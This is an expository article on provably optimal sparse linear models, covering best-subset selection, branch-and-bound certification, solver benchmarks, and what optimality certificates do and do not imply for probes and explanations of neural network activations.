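# Provably smallest sparse linear explanations, and what their guarantees mean for neural activations

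## Sparse linear models as explanations, and two ways to apply them to activations

A sparse linear explanation is a weighted sum of a few quantities that approximates another quantity of interest. Statisticians have long fitted such sums to data, and researchers now also fit them to neural networks, hoping to describe part of what a network does in a formula short enough to read. The hard part is choosing which quantities to include. Best-subset selection finds the linear model that fits best among all those with at most a fixed number of predictors, and exact methods for it also prove that no other model within that limit fits better. This proof is about the formula and the data it was fitted to, so how much it implies about a network depends on what the formula approximates and how well.

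A linear model multiplies each predictor by a number, its coefficient, and adds the results to a constant. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, built one for apartments on the Upper West Side of New York:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

Each coefficient is the change in the prediction when its predictor rises by one unit and the other stays fixed. For a one-bathroom apartment of 750 square feet, the formula gives $840,000, and the apartment sold for $849,000. For a two-bathroom apartment of 1,990 square feet, it gives $2,430,000, and the apartment sold for $2,900,000. Squared loss is the sum of the squared errors, so the second apartment adds about 2,700 times as much to the loss as the first.

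R² is the share of the variation in the data that a model accounts for. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the model's squared loss to the squared loss of always guessing the average. R² is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for a model that does no better than guessing the average. The apartment formula has an R² of 0.82, so it accounts for 82% of the variation in price.

The data included eight features for each apartment, including the number of bedrooms, the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. The formula gives six of them a coefficient of zero. The features with nonzero coefficients, here bathrooms and square feet, form the model's support, and the budget k is the maximum size of the support, here two. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also added the other six features to the model, and its accuracy hardly changed.

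### Why people want few predictors

The usual argument for a small budget is psychological. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (Koriche, Lagniez and Tran, 2026) cites classic studies in which people hold about seven items in short-term memory but can reason about only four or five interacting variables at once. A rule with more conditions than that may be correct but of little use to a loan applicant.

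Experiments support part of this. A short formula is easier to simulate, but that alone does not make its errors easier to catch. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues randomly assigned 1,250 people to see the apartment model with two or eight features and with its coefficients visible or hidden, or to see no model. People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict. They did not follow its predictions more closely, though doing so would have made their own estimates more accurate. People who could see coefficients, whether two or eight, were worse at correcting the model's inflated price for a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. That gap essentially disappeared in a later experiment when an on-screen note pointed out the odd layout, so information overload is a plausible cause.

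People also don't always prefer the shortest explanation. In a user study of meeting schedules, *Explainable Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems* (2025) found that 64% of participants thought a justification citing two people's preferences was easier to understand than one citing three, rising to 81% when the difference in length was larger. But when *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) let people choose among explanations of an image classifier with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts, 82% picked 8, 16 or 32. Some wrote that they would accept more concepts for a more accurate explanation. The budget is therefore the user's choice and can't be derived from a theorem.

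### Why choosing the support is hard

Bertsimas, King and Mazumder (2015), in *Best Subset Selection via a Modern Optimization Lens*, state the problem in its standard form. Given a target y and a table X with p predictors, find the coefficients β that

minimize ½‖y − Xβ‖² subject to ‖β‖₀ ≤ k,

where ‖β‖₀ counts the nonzero coefficients. Once someone has fixed the support, the rest is ordinary least squares, which a computer solves almost instantly. The trouble is the number of supports. There are "p choose k" of them, or p! / (k!(p − k)!). For two features out of eight this comes to 28, and one can simply fit them all.

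The count is much larger for a neural network. The largest language model studied in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) is Pythia 6.9B, which has 524,288 neurons in 32 layers, or 16,384 per layer. A neuron here is a single number that the network computes. There are about 9.8 × 10¹⁸ ways to choose 5 neurons from one such layer. Fitting a linear model to each choice would take more than 300 years at a billion models per second.

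A large number of candidate solutions does not by itself make a problem hard, because algorithms can often avoid checking them all. But Natarajan (1995), in *Sparse approximate solutions to linear systems*, proved that finding the fewest nonzero coefficients that bring the error under a given threshold is NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every instance in polynomial time unless P = NP. Nguyen, Soussen and colleagues (2019), in *NP-hardness of ℓ0 minimization problems*, distinguish this problem from two related ones. The first is to minimize the error with a limited number of nonzero coefficients, which they credit Davis, Mallat and Avellaneda with proving NP-hard. The second is to minimize the error plus a fixed penalty for each nonzero coefficient. They found gaps in earlier proofs that this second problem is NP-hard and gave a new proof for penalties below 3.

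The idea behind these proofs is to turn an NP-complete puzzle into a best-subset selection problem. Given m items and a list of triples of those items, the puzzle is to decide whether some of the triples cover every item exactly once. Each triple becomes a predictor that equals 1 on its three items and 0 elsewhere, and the target equals 1 on every item. A model with m/3 predictors can cover at most m items, so it fits the target perfectly only if its triples never overlap. A fast general method for best-subset selection would therefore also solve the puzzle quickly.

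The construction also links the two senses of "smallest", because proving the lowest loss for each number of predictors also proves how few predictors a given accuracy requires. For example, if an exact method proves that no model with four predictors reaches the required accuracy, and then finds one with five that does, five is the smallest possible size.

Finding an approximate answer is also hard in general. In *Variable Selection is Hard*, Foster, Karloff and Thaler (2014) consider targets that some k predictors fit exactly. Under a standard hypothesis of complexity theory, they show that no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a good fit to such targets, even if it may use many more than k predictors and leave some error. Natarajan proved a guarantee for the greedy method, which adds one predictor at a time, but his bound on the number of predictors it selects loosens as the predictors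 come closer to being linear combinations of one another.

All of this describes the worst case, and real datasets are often easier. Standard statistical packages used to handle at most about 30 predictors. Bertsimas and colleagues used an integer-optimization solver, which can rule out whole families of supports without fitting each one. They proved optimality within minutes for problems with hundreds of predictors and thousands of observations. With one or two thousand predictors and at most a hundred observations, they found near-optimal models in minutes, but proving optimality took hours.

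### Activations, neurons and probes

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. An activation is a number, or a vector of numbers, that the network computes along the way. In the language models that Gurnee and colleagues studied, each layer contains a block that multiplies a vector by a matrix of learned weights, applies a fixed nonlinear function to each coordinate, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. They use "neuron" only for a coordinate of the vector that the nonlinear function outputs.

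The restriction matters because the budget limits the number of coordinates, and a vector that is sparse in one set of coordinates is usually dense in another. The nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which gives some reason to expect individual neurons to be meaningful. This reason doesn't apply to the coordinates of the vectors passed between layers, because one could rotate their axes and adjust the weights to match without changing the network's behavior. A search for five important coordinates in those vectors may find nothing, even if the information is present along some direction.

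A probe is a simple classifier or regression model that predicts a property of the input from a network's activations. To build one, a researcher collects texts labeled, for example, as French or not French, runs them through the network, records the activations, and fits the probe to predict each text's label from its activations. A sparse probe may use at most k activation coordinates, so choosing them is a subset-selection problem.

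Most researchers do not solve that problem exactly. For each of 113 labeling tasks, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) ranks neurons by how much their average activation differs between the two classes, then fits a classifier to the top k. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) applies the same kind of ranking to the latents of a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. This kind of ranking scores each coordinate separately, so two neurons that are near copies of each other can both rank high even though the second adds almost nothing to the first. Best-subset selection instead evaluates the k coordinates together.

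### Three uses, and where the approximation enters

The apartment formula that people saw was the entire model. When a linear formula explains a network, it always describes something more complicated than itself, and researchers set up the regression in three ways.

One way is to predict the network's output from features of its input. The formula is then a surrogate, a simple imitation of the larger model. Koriche and colleagues illustrate this with an invented applicant to whom a model assigns an interest rate of 8%. Their two-predictor explanation splits the rate into −3 percentage points for a low debt ratio and +11 for a short credit history. A list of the two features alone would not show that one lowers the rate and the other raises it. The method only queries the model for its outputs, so it uses no activations.

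A sparse probe predicts a human label from the activations of a few neurons. The researcher knows these activations exactly, because the network computed them. The remaining error is the part of the label that no weighted sum of the chosen neurons can reproduce. A large error may mean that the information is elsewhere in the network, that recovering it requires more neurons or a nonlinear readout, or that the human category doesn't match anything the network represents.

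The second use instead makes an activation the target, and the predictors may be human concepts, inputs to the network, or directions from a learned dictionary. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, describe neurons of an image classifier with sums such as "w₁ × dog + w₂ × pet". One neuron's formula begins 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled, and the neuron also responds, more weakly, to dog-like animals. Here the error is part of the network's own computation that the explanation omits. If the formula has an R² of 0.6, 40% of the variation in the neuron's activation is unexplained, and later layers may depend on it. The predictors can also be inexact. Where human labels are lacking, Oikarinen and Weng use a second network to estimate how likely each concept is to appear in an image.

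The last two uses are easy to confuse, partly because they coincide in the simplest case. With one neuron, one concept and squared loss, predicting either from the other gives the same R², which is their squared correlation. With larger budgets, a probe uses several neurons together to predict one label, while a regression on an activation uses several concepts together to predict one neuron. These are different problems, so a proof of optimality for one doesn't apply to the other.

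### Four claims inside "provably minimal"

The claim that five neurons are provably the best five for detecting French text could mean at least four things. The narrowest is that they are optimal on the dataset, meaning that no other set of five candidate neurons does better on these texts under the chosen loss. An exact method can prove this. In the apartment example, anyone could check the equivalent claim by fitting all 28 pairs.

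The five neurons that fit one sample best may not be the best five on another. This risk grows with the number of candidates, because among 10¹⁸ subsets some will fit a limited sample well by luck. The claim that the five are optimal on new data is therefore statistical, and it needs support from fresh data or from a theorem about sample size.

Proving that no support is better than the one a solver returns does not prove that it is unique. A solver normally returns only one support, and others may tie with it or do negligibly worse. For example, the total number of rooms might replace square footage with little loss of accuracy. Gurnee and colleagues warn of the same problem in networks, where a search for the sparsest classifier can miss important neurons that are redundant within the dataset. The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) repeats this warning.

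Accurate prediction doesn't establish the strongest interpretation, that the network uses these five neurons to handle French. The apartment formula shows why. It adds $350,000 for every bathroom, which works for ordinary layouts, but it predicted a price of $1,190,000 for a real one-bedroom apartment with two bathrooms, well above its sale price. The number of bathrooms predicted prices across the neighborhood, but the second bathroom did not add $350,000 to that apartment's value. Similarly, a neuron's activation can closely track a label while the rest of the network makes little use of it. Testing whether the network uses a neuron requires changing its activation and observing the effect on the output, which regression on recorded activations does not do.

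## What a certificate of optimality proves

An exact solver for best-subset selection returns a model and a proven lower bound on the loss of any model within the sparsity budget. When the returned model's loss equals this bound, the model is optimal and the bound is its certificate. A heuristic such as greedy selection may return the same model, but without a bound we can't tell whether a better one exists.

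Proving that a model is optimal usually takes longer than finding it. On a diabetes dataset with 350 observations and 64 predictors, Bertsimas and colleagues' solver found the best models with six and seven predictors within seconds, then took 10 to 20 minutes to raise the lower bound far enough to certify them.

### A budget or a price

Most recent solvers add a ridge penalty to the loss, a cost on the squared size of the coefficients. The budget form of the problem is then to

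minimize ½‖y − Xβ‖² + λ₂‖β‖² subject to ‖β‖₀ ≤ k,

where λ₂ sets the strength of the ridge penalty. The penalty form has no budget and charges a price λ₀ for each predictor:

minimize ½‖y − Xβ‖² + λ₀‖β‖₀ + λ₂‖β‖².

If the penalty form has a solution with five predictors, that solution is also the best model for a budget of five, because a better model of the same size would have the same λ₀ penalty and a lower total. The converse fails, because the best model for a given budget may not solve the penalty form for any λ₀. Suppose the best single predictor leaves 90% of the variance unexplained and the best pair leaves none. If loss is the share of variance left unexplained and we ignore the ridge penalty, the total is 1 for the empty model, 0.9 + λ₀ for the single predictor and 2λ₀ for the pair. The pair has the lowest total when λ₀ is below 0.5 and the empty model does when λ₀ is above 0.5,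 so no value of λ₀ selects one predictor. Only the budget form lets a user choose the number of predictors exactly, as Bertsimas and colleagues point out.

### On/off variables

To count predictors, a solver gives each one a switch zᵢ, which equals 1 if the model may use predictor i and 0 if it may not. It also needs a number M at least as large as any coefficient in the best model, ignoring signs. The budget form becomes

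minimize ½‖y − Xβ‖² + λ₂Σβᵢ²
subject to −Mzᵢ ≤ βᵢ ≤ Mzᵢ, zᵢ ∈ {0, 1} and Σzᵢ ≤ k.

This is a mixed-integer program because the switches must be whole numbers, while the coefficients need not be. A switch at 0 forces its coefficient to 0, and a switch at 1 allows any coefficient between −M and M. The penalty form drops the limit on Σzᵢ and adds λ₀Σzᵢ to the objective.

The whole-number requirement makes the problem hard. The relaxation removes it and lets each switch take any value between 0 and 1. The resulting problem is convex, so every local minimum is a global one, and a computer can solve it efficiently. Every model with whole-number switches still satisfies the relaxed constraints, so the relaxed minimum cannot be higher than the true one and is therefore a lower bound on it.

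That bound can be much too low. If M is 10, a coefficient of 1 needs a switch of only 0.1, so a budget of 2 allows twenty such coefficients. *Sparse Regression at Scale* (Hazimeh, Mazumder and Saab, 2021) tightens the bound with the perspective form of the ridge penalty, which replaces each βᵢ² in the penalty with a new variable sᵢ and requires that βᵢ² ≤ sᵢzᵢ. When the switch is 1, sᵢ is βᵢ² and the penalty is unchanged. When the switch is 0.1, a coefficient of 1 needs an sᵢ of at least 10, so its ridge penalty is ten times higher. This higher penalty on fractional switches raises the relaxed minimum toward the true one. A switch at 0 still forces the coefficient to 0, so a solver with a positive ridge penalty can drop M.

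### Branch-and-bound

A single relaxation rarely settles the matter. Branch-and-bound divides the supports into groups and bounds each group separately. Lucas, Meng and Mazumder (2026), in *A GPU-accelerated Nonlinear Branch-and-Bound Framework for Sparse Linear Models*, describe a typical version:

1. Solve the relaxation over all supports to get a lower bound.
2. Find a feasible model, for example by rounding each switch to 0 or 1 and refitting the coefficients. Its loss is an upper bound on the minimum. Keep the best model found so far.
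3. Pick an undecided predictor and branch: create one subproblem that excludes it and one that includes it.
4. Solve the relaxation of each subproblem, which gives a lower bound for all the supports in it, and look for better feasible models.
5. Prune any subproblem whose lower bound is at least as high as the loss of the best model found. Nothing inside it can improve on that model.
6. Take the smallest lower bound among the remaining subproblems as the overall lower bound. Stop when the optimality gap, (upper bound − lower bound) / upper bound, falls to a chosen tolerance. Otherwise, branch again.

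A small example shows how this avoids checking every support. Four uncorrelated predictors explain 0.40, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10 of the variance of a target, and the budget is two predictors. Because the predictors are uncorrelated, their shares add up, so the pair {x₁, x₂} explains 0.70 and leaves 0.30 unexplained. This pair is the first feasible model. In this example, ignoring the budget and using every predictor that a subproblem still allows gives a sufficient lower bound on its unexplained variance.

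| Subproblem | Pairs in it | Lower bound | What the solver does |
|---|---|---|---|
| All supports | 6 | 0.05 | Branches on x₁ |
| Without x₁ | 3 | 0.45 | Prunes |
| With x₁ | 3 | 0.05 | Branches on x₂ |
| With x₁, without x₂ | 2 | 0.35 | Prunes |
| With x₁ and x₂ | 1 | 0.30 | Reaches a single pair |

Without x₁, even all three remaining predictors together explain only 0.55 and leave a loss of 0.45. This is worse than 0.30, so the solver rejects three pairs without fitting any of them. With x₁ but without x₂, the remaining predictors leave a loss of at least 0.35, which rules out two more pairs. Only {x₁, x₂} remains, and its loss of 0.30 is now also the lower bound. The gap was 83% until the last branching and then fell to zero. Pruning saves little work with six pairs, but one pruned branch of a large problem can contain trillions of supports.

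### Where the bounds come from

Tighter lower bounds let the search prune branches earlier. Bertsimas and colleagues show that relaxing the switches is equivalent to limiting the absolute value of each coefficient to M and the sum of these absolute values to kM. In the example, the largest coefficient of the best pair is √0.40, or about 0.63, so this is the smallest valid M. Using this value raises the first lower bound from 0.05 to about 0.15. With M = 1, the limit on the sum is 2, but the four coefficients add up to only 1.88, so the bound stays at 0.05.

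*OKRidge* (Liu, Rosen and colleagues, 2023) derives a lower bound on the loss that takes little more computation than one ordinary ridge regression. The method first fits all the predictors at once. A model with k predictors must set the other coefficients to zero, and each coefficient set to zero raises the loss by at least its fitted value squared times λ₂ + λ, where λ can be as large as the smallest eigenvalue of XᵀX. The sum of these minimum increases is lowest when the coefficients removed are the smallest in absolute value, so the lower bound is the loss of the full fit plus that sum.

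For the four uncorrelated predictors, scaled to unit length, the eigenvalue is 1 and the bound is 0.05 + 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.30, which completes the proof without branching. The eigenvalue approaches zero when one predictor is nearly a linear combination of others, and it is exactly zero when there are more predictors than observations. In those cases only the ridge penalty raises the bound above the loss of the full fit, which is one reason correlated predictors and weak ridge penalties make certification slow.

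Solvers for large problems also solve each relaxation with an iterative method that stops slightly short of the minimum. The objective at that point is slightly too high to be a lower bound, and pruning with it could discard the best support. In *GPU-friendly and Linearly Convergent First-order Methods for Certifying Optimal k-sparse GLMs*, Liu, Lodi and Shafiee (2026) use the dual problem to obtain what they call safe lower bounds. The dual is a second function whose values never exceed the relaxed minimum, so even a rough solution gives a valid bound, and a better solution gives a tighter one. Lucas and colleagues do the same by inserting the residuals of their approximate solution into a dual formula.

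Commercial solvers such as Gurobi often use cutting planes. A plane tangent to a convex loss never rises above it, so the solver gets a lower bound by minimizing the highest of its planes so far. It then adds another plane at the solution and repeats. Hazimeh and colleagues compared their solver with a method by Bertsimas and Van Parys that applies this idea to the switches alone. With 1,000 predictors and a strong ridge penalty, the cutting-plane method finished in 0.08 seconds. With a penalty one-tenth as strong, which recovered the true coefficients best, it still had a gap of 34% after four hours.

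### A case where greedy selection fails

Greedy selection would have found the right pair in the example above, because when predictors are uncorrelated, each one's contribution to the fit doesn't depend on the others. It can choose wrongly when predictors are correlated. Let x₁ and x₂ be uncorrelated with equal variance, and let y = x₁ + x₂. Each alone has an R² of 0.50. A third predictor, x₃, is a noisy copy of y whose correlation with y is 0.9, so its R² is 0.81.

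Greedy selection takes x₃ first. Adding x₁ helps little, because x₃ already carries much of the same information: x₁ has a correlation of 0.707 with y and 0.636 with x₃. The R² of the two together is

(0.81 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.9 × 0.707 × 0.636) / (1 − 0.636²) ≈ 0.84.

By symmetry, x₂ does no better. The pair {x₁, x₂} has an R² of 1, but greedy selection never tests that pair because it cannot remove x₃. It reaches a perfect fit only with all three predictors, which wrongly suggests that a perfect explanation needs three.

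*Convex Relaxations for Subset Selection* (Bach, Ahipaşaoğlu and d'Aspremont, 2018) reports tests on 160 small artificial problems. Greedy selection reached the optimum in 105 of them, and random sampling guided by a relaxation, followed by greedy improvement, reached it in 113. OKRidge uses a beam search, which keeps several of the best partial supports at each step. Keeping two would be enough to solve the example, because {x₁} would be kept alongside {x₃}.

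Heuristics often find the optimum. Liu, Rosen and colleagues report that many heuristics, including their own beam search, did so on the synthetic benchmarks used to test certification speed. But when they tried to recover the equations of a physical system, the Hopf bifurcation, from 21 highly correlated candidate terms, all the heuristics they compared with OKRidge failed. A user who has only a heuristic's answer cannot tell whether it is the optimum.

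### Certifying size

Proving that a size is the smallest that reaches a given accuracy can take less work than proving the lowest loss at each size. Bach and colleagues write ψ(k) for the lowest loss that any model with at most k predictors can reach. Increasing k never raises ψ(k).

If the user accepts any loss up to ε, certifying k as the smallest size requires a model with k predictors and a loss of at most ε, plus a proof that ψ(k − 1) is greater than ε. A lower bound on ψ(k − 1) that exceeds ε is enough, and it also rules out all smaller sizes. The solver doesn't have to find the best model with k − 1 predictors, and the model with k predictors doesn't have to be the best of its size.

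In the example with four uncorrelated predictors, ψ falls from 1 to 0.60, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05 as the budget grows from zero to four. Suppose the user accepts a loss of up to 0.35. The pair {x₁, x₂} has a loss of 0.30, so two predictors are enough. For a budget of one, the relaxation with M = 0.63 gives a lower bound of 0.44 before any branching. The best single predictor has a loss of 0.60, so the gap is 26%, and the search for the best single predictor would have to continue. But the lower bound of 0.44 exceeds 0.35, so no single predictor is enough and two is the smallest size.

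The solver has to do more work when the margin is small. With a tolerance of 0.59, it would have to raise the bound for one predictor almost to 0.60. If it ran out of time with the bound still below the tolerance, the smallest size could still be either one or two.

A solver for the penalty form can also supply the proof. If it shows that no model has a penalized loss below V when the penalty is λ₀ per predictor, then every model with k − 1 predictors has a loss of at least V − λ₀(k − 1). In the example, with a penalty of 0.20 per predictor, the pair has the lowest penalized loss, 0.30 + 0.40 = 0.70. Every model with one predictor must therefore have a loss of at least 0.70 − 0.20 = 0.50, which again exceeds the tolerance.

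With a ridge penalty, the solver bounds the sum of the loss and the penalty. A model with k − 1 large coefficients could therefore have a loss below ε but a sum above it. If each coefficient is at most M in absolute value, the penalty is at most λ₂(k − 1)M², and subtracting this from the lower bound gives a valid lower bound on the loss alone. Alternatively, one can apply the tolerance to the sum from the start.

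### What the certificate depends on

A certificate of optimality applies only to the problem the solver was given. For example, a target might equal 5a − 5b, where the predictors a and b have unit variance and a correlation of 0.98. Two other predictors, c and d, are uncorrelated with each other and each explain 40% of the target's variance. The pair {a, b} fits the target perfectly, while {c, d} leaves 20% of the variance unexplained.

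Setting M to 2 rules out the coefficients 5 and −5. The best fit using {a, b} is then 2a − 2b, which leaves an error of 0.36. The solver returns {c, d} instead, with an optimality gap of zero. The coefficients of c and d are about 0.63, far from the limit, so the output doesn't show that M was too small. The certificate proves that {c, d} is the best pair only when coefficients must stay between −2 and 2.

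Bertsimas and colleagues give a way to prove that M is large enough. For each coefficient, they compute the largest value it could have in any model that fits at least as well as the best one found, ignoring the budget. This works when there are more observations than predictors, but otherwise the answer may be infinite. As a shortcut, they also suggest multiplying the largest coefficient of a good solution by a factor such as 1.5. Lucas and colleagues use this factor in their experiments, and Hazimeh and colleagues use a factor of 10 on a genetics dataset. These choices are sensible but unproven, so strictly the resulting certificates cover only models within the limit. Liu, Lodi and Shafiee avoid this ambiguity by defining the problem to include the limit.

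Solvers can also work without M, using either the perspective form or a constraint called a special ordered set, which requires that either βᵢ or 1 − zᵢ be zero. However, solving takes longer without M. With a million predictors, Hazimeh and colleagues needed 1,112 seconds with M at 1.5 times its smallest valid value and 11,010 seconds with no M.

The ridge penalty can also change which pair is optimal. In the same example, with loss again measured as the share of variance left unexplained, a ridge strength of 0.01 adds 0.50 to the objective for the perfect fit 5a − 5b. Shrinking the coefficients lowers the total for {a, b} to 0.33, but {c, d} totals only 0.21. A solver would correctly certify {c, d} as the best pair under that penalty, although {a, b} fits the data better. Stronger penalties also make certification faster, so a user has a reason to choose one stronger than the explanation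 requires.

Similarly, a support proven best under one loss may not be best under another. Bertsimas and colleagues extend their method to absolute errors, which give outliers less weight, and Liu, Lodi and Shafiee also handle logistic regression, which suits yes-or-no labels.

The tolerance also allows a certified solution to be slightly worse than the best one. In the published tests, L0BnB, the solver of Hazimeh and colleagues, and the GPU solver of Lucas and colleagues both stopped at a gap of 1%, while OKRidge used 0.01%. At 1%, a pair that leaves 0.302 would pass as optimal even if another leaves 0.300. In the penalty form, the percentage applies to the total of the loss and the penalty. If the total is 0.70 and the loss is 0.30, a gap of 1% of the total is more than 2% of the loss.

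### Filtering the candidates

The certificate also covers only the predictors on the candidate list. When researchers shorten a long list of neurons with a quick ranking before running the solver, the certificate doesn't cover supports that contain a discarded neuron. In the example where y = x₁ + x₂, keeping the two predictors with the highest individual correlations would retain x₃ and either x₁ or x₂. An exact solver would then certify that pair, with an R² of 0.84, as the best available, even though x₁ and x₂ together fit y exactly.

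Safe screening shortens the list without this drawback, because it removes a predictor only after proving that no optimal model contains it. It computes a lower bound on the loss of any model that includes the predictor. If that bound exceeds the loss of a model already found, it removes the predictor.

For the four uncorrelated predictors, the OKRidge bound for the best pair adds the shares of the two predictors left out to the 0.05 that no predictor explains. If x₄ must be in the pair, its best partner is x₁, which leaves out x₂ and x₃ and gives a bound of 0.05 + 0.30 + 0.15 = 0.50. The pair {x₁, x₂} leaves only 0.30 unexplained, so x₄ cannot belong to the best pair. Requiring x₃ instead gives a bound of 0.45, which rules it out as well. Only x₁ and x₂ remain, and the claim of optimality still covers all four predictors.

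Atamtürk and Gómez derived screening rules of this kind from the perspective form, and Hazimeh and colleagues describe them as a potentially very effective first step. The rules can remove a candidate only when the bounds are tight enough to rule it out, so a loose relaxation leaves most of the list intact.

L0BnB uses a different shortcut that also preserves the proof. It solves each relaxation on a small active set of predictors, then checks whether any other predictor would improve the solution. If so, it adds those predictors and solves again. Once no other predictor would help, the solution holds for the full list, even though most of the computation used a small part of it.

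### How large a problem solvers can finish

Bertsimas and colleagues certified problems with hundreds of predictors using general-purpose software. Newer solvers can handle far more, mostly because researchers wrote them for this problem alone. L0BnB, by Hazimeh and colleagues, solves its relaxations with coordinate descent, which adjusts one coefficient at a time, and starts each subproblem from the solution of the one it came from. On a test with 10,000 predictors, 1,000 observations and 10 predictors in the true model, L0BnB took 3 seconds. The commercial solver MOSEK took 1,697 seconds, and Gurobi still had a gap of 15% after four hours. When Hazimeh and colleagues kept their branch-and-bound but replaced coordinate descent with MOSEK's method, the time rose to 3,802 seconds, so most of the gain came from faster relaxations.

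L0BnB also certified models for a genetics dataset with 71 observations and about 8.4 million predictors, most of them products of two genes' measurements. With the ridge strength that cross-validation selected, every model of up to 15 predictors took less than a minute. At one-tenth of that strength, a model with six predictors took about 20 times as long.

These results depend heavily on the data. Hazimeh and colleagues varied one condition at a time on synthetic problems:

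| Condition | Easier case | Harder case |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge strength, relative to the value that best recovers the true coefficients (1,000,000 predictors) | 10 times: 8 seconds | One-tenth: 23% gap after 4 hours |
| Correlation between neighboring predictors (100,000 predictors) | 0.1: 35 seconds | 0.9: 13% gap after 2 hours |
| Ratio of signal variance to noise variance (1,000 predictors) | 5: 0.8 seconds | 0.5: 231 seconds |
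| Predictors in the true model (10,000 predictors) | 10: 4 seconds | 20: 10% gap after 2 hours |
| Observations (10,000 predictors) | 1,000: 11 seconds | 100: 42% gap after 2 hours |
| Coefficient limit M (1,000,000 predictors) | Smallest valid value: 121 seconds | No limit: 11,010 seconds |

The researchers also helped the solver by using the true coefficients, which they wouldn't know in practice, to choose M and the reference value for the ridge strength.

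OKRidge works with a budget and a much weaker ridge penalty. With 100,000 observations, up to 5,000 predictors and a budget of 10, it was generally orders of magnitude faster than Gurobi. Gurobi was faster when there were fewer than about 100 predictors. With 3,000 predictors, no method finished within an hour when there were nearly as many predictors as observations or when the correlation parameter was 0.9, but OKRidge had the smallest remaining gap in those cases.

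Both 2026 methods solve the relaxations on graphics processors (GPUs), which are fast at applying the same operation to many numbers at once. Coordinate descent suits GPUs poorly because each step depends on the previous one, so Lucas and colleagues replaced it with a method that updates all coefficients together. On a problem with 10,000 observations and 100,000 predictors, their solver took 257 seconds on an Nvidia A100. The same algorithm took about 35 times as long on conventional processors (8,911 seconds), and L0BnB took about 6 times as long (1,514 seconds). The GPU solver can also process subproblems in batches. On the largest synthetic problem, batches of 100 increased the number of subproblems solved per second more than 25-fold and used 62% more memory.

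The GPU solver's advantage shows up on hard problems. With 30,000 predictors, of which only five mattered, L0BnB finished in 1.4 seconds and the GPU solver in 19 seconds. When 20 mattered, the GPU solver took about 25 minutes, and L0BnB did not finish in four hours. At the highest noise level, neither finished, although the GPU solver processed more than 100,000 subproblems.

Liu, Lodi and Shafiee also used an A100 and required a much smaller gap of one part in a million. For a linear problem with 16,000 observations and 16,000 predictors, the GPU cut the first relaxation from 12.5 seconds to 0.9. It cut the full certification only from 31 seconds to 15, because the search for feasible models still ran on CPUs.

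Their tests on real data show that the number of predictors is a poor measure of difficulty. On a drug-discovery dataset with 89,989 predictors, the solver certified a logistic model with 25 predictors in 84 seconds, after 165 subproblems. On a dataset of bank customers with only 4,735 predictors, certifying a linear model with 6 took 83 seconds, and one with 10 took 52 minutes and more than 34,000 subproblems. A layer of 16,384 neurons falls between these sizes, but whether a solver can certify a choice of neurons depends on how correlated the activations are, how many neurons the user wants and how well they predict the target.

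## Minimality when the target is not linear

A certificate of optimality compares linear models only with one another. A neuron's activation is usually a nonlinear function of the available predictors, so even the best linear model may fit it poorly. The proof of optimality still holds, because squared loss splits into a part that depends on the coefficients and a part that doesn't.

### Splitting the loss

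Fit an ordinary least-squares model with a constant and every candidate predictor. Its predictions, Py, are the linear projection of the target y. For any coefficients β,

‖y − Xβ‖² = ‖y − Py‖² + ‖Py − Xβ‖².

This follows from squaring y − Xβ = (y − Py) + (Py − Xβ). The least-squares residuals y − Py are orthogonal to every predictor, and so to every weighted sum of predictors. Py − Xβ is such a sum, so the cross term is zero.

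The term ‖y − Py‖² is the approximation error on the dataset. It is the same for every β, so only the distance from the linear model to the projection can change. The best five predictors of an activation are therefore also the best five predictors of its projection. This still holds with a ridge penalty, which adds the same amount to both problems. *The adaptive and the thresholded Lasso for potentially misspecified models* (van de Geer, Bühlmann and Zhou, 2010) uses the same orthogonality to extend a theory of variable selection to nonlinear targets.

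Logistic loss doesn't split in this way, but the equivalence still holds because the loss depends on the labels only through their products with the predictors, which are the same for y and Py. The equivalence doesn't hold for absolute errors.

A certificate for an activation is valid on the dataset but gives no information about the activation's nonlinear part. Two neurons with the same projection get the same certified support, no matter how much they differ otherwise.

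The split also affects how to read an optimality gap. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.40, of which 0.33 is approximation error. Selection can change only the other 0.07. A 1% gap is 0.004, or about 6% of that 0.07. Subtracting the approximation error from both bounds before computing the gap corrects for this and takes only one extra least-squares fit.

This correction needs more observations than predictors. With 16,384 neurons and 10,000 texts, a least-squares fit can usually reproduce any target exactly, even random numbers. The approximation error on the dataset is then zero, although it may be large over the whole distribution of inputs.

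The same identity holds for a distribution, with averages in place of sums. *Models as Approximations, Part I* (Buja, Berk and colleagues, 2014) splits the population loss further, into "noise", the variation in the target that remains when all the predictors are fixed, and "nonlinearity", the difference between the target's average at given predictor values and the best linear fit. Human labels usually have some noise, but an activation has none if the predictors determine it completely.

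### XOR and AND

Two logical functions show how much a linear model can miss. Let x₁ and x₂ be independent inputs, each +1 or −1 with equal probability.

XOR is 1 when its two inputs differ and 0 when they match. When x₁ and x₂ are each ±1 and all four combinations are equally common, XOR averages one half whatever the value of either input. Neither input is therefore correlated with XOR, and its linear projection is the constant one half. An exact solver certifies the empty model as the best one for any budget, which is correct even though the two inputs determine the target completely. If the candidate list included the product x₁x₂, that single predictor would give an R² of 1.

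AND is 1 when both inputs are +1 and 0 otherwise:

AND = ¼ + ¼x₁ + ¼x₂ + ¼x₁x₂.

The last three terms are uncorrelated and each contributes 1/16 to a total variance of 3/16. One input therefore gives an R² of 1/3 and both give 2/3. The product term accounts for the remaining third, which is the approximation error.

The best linear model of AND, ¼ + ¼x₁ + ¼x₂, predicts 0.75 when both inputs are +1, 0.25 when only one is, and −0.25 when neither is. With a cutoff at 0.5, a probe could therefore classify AND perfectly, even though its R² as a regression is only 0.67. No cutoff on a linear model's predictions classifies XOR perfectly.

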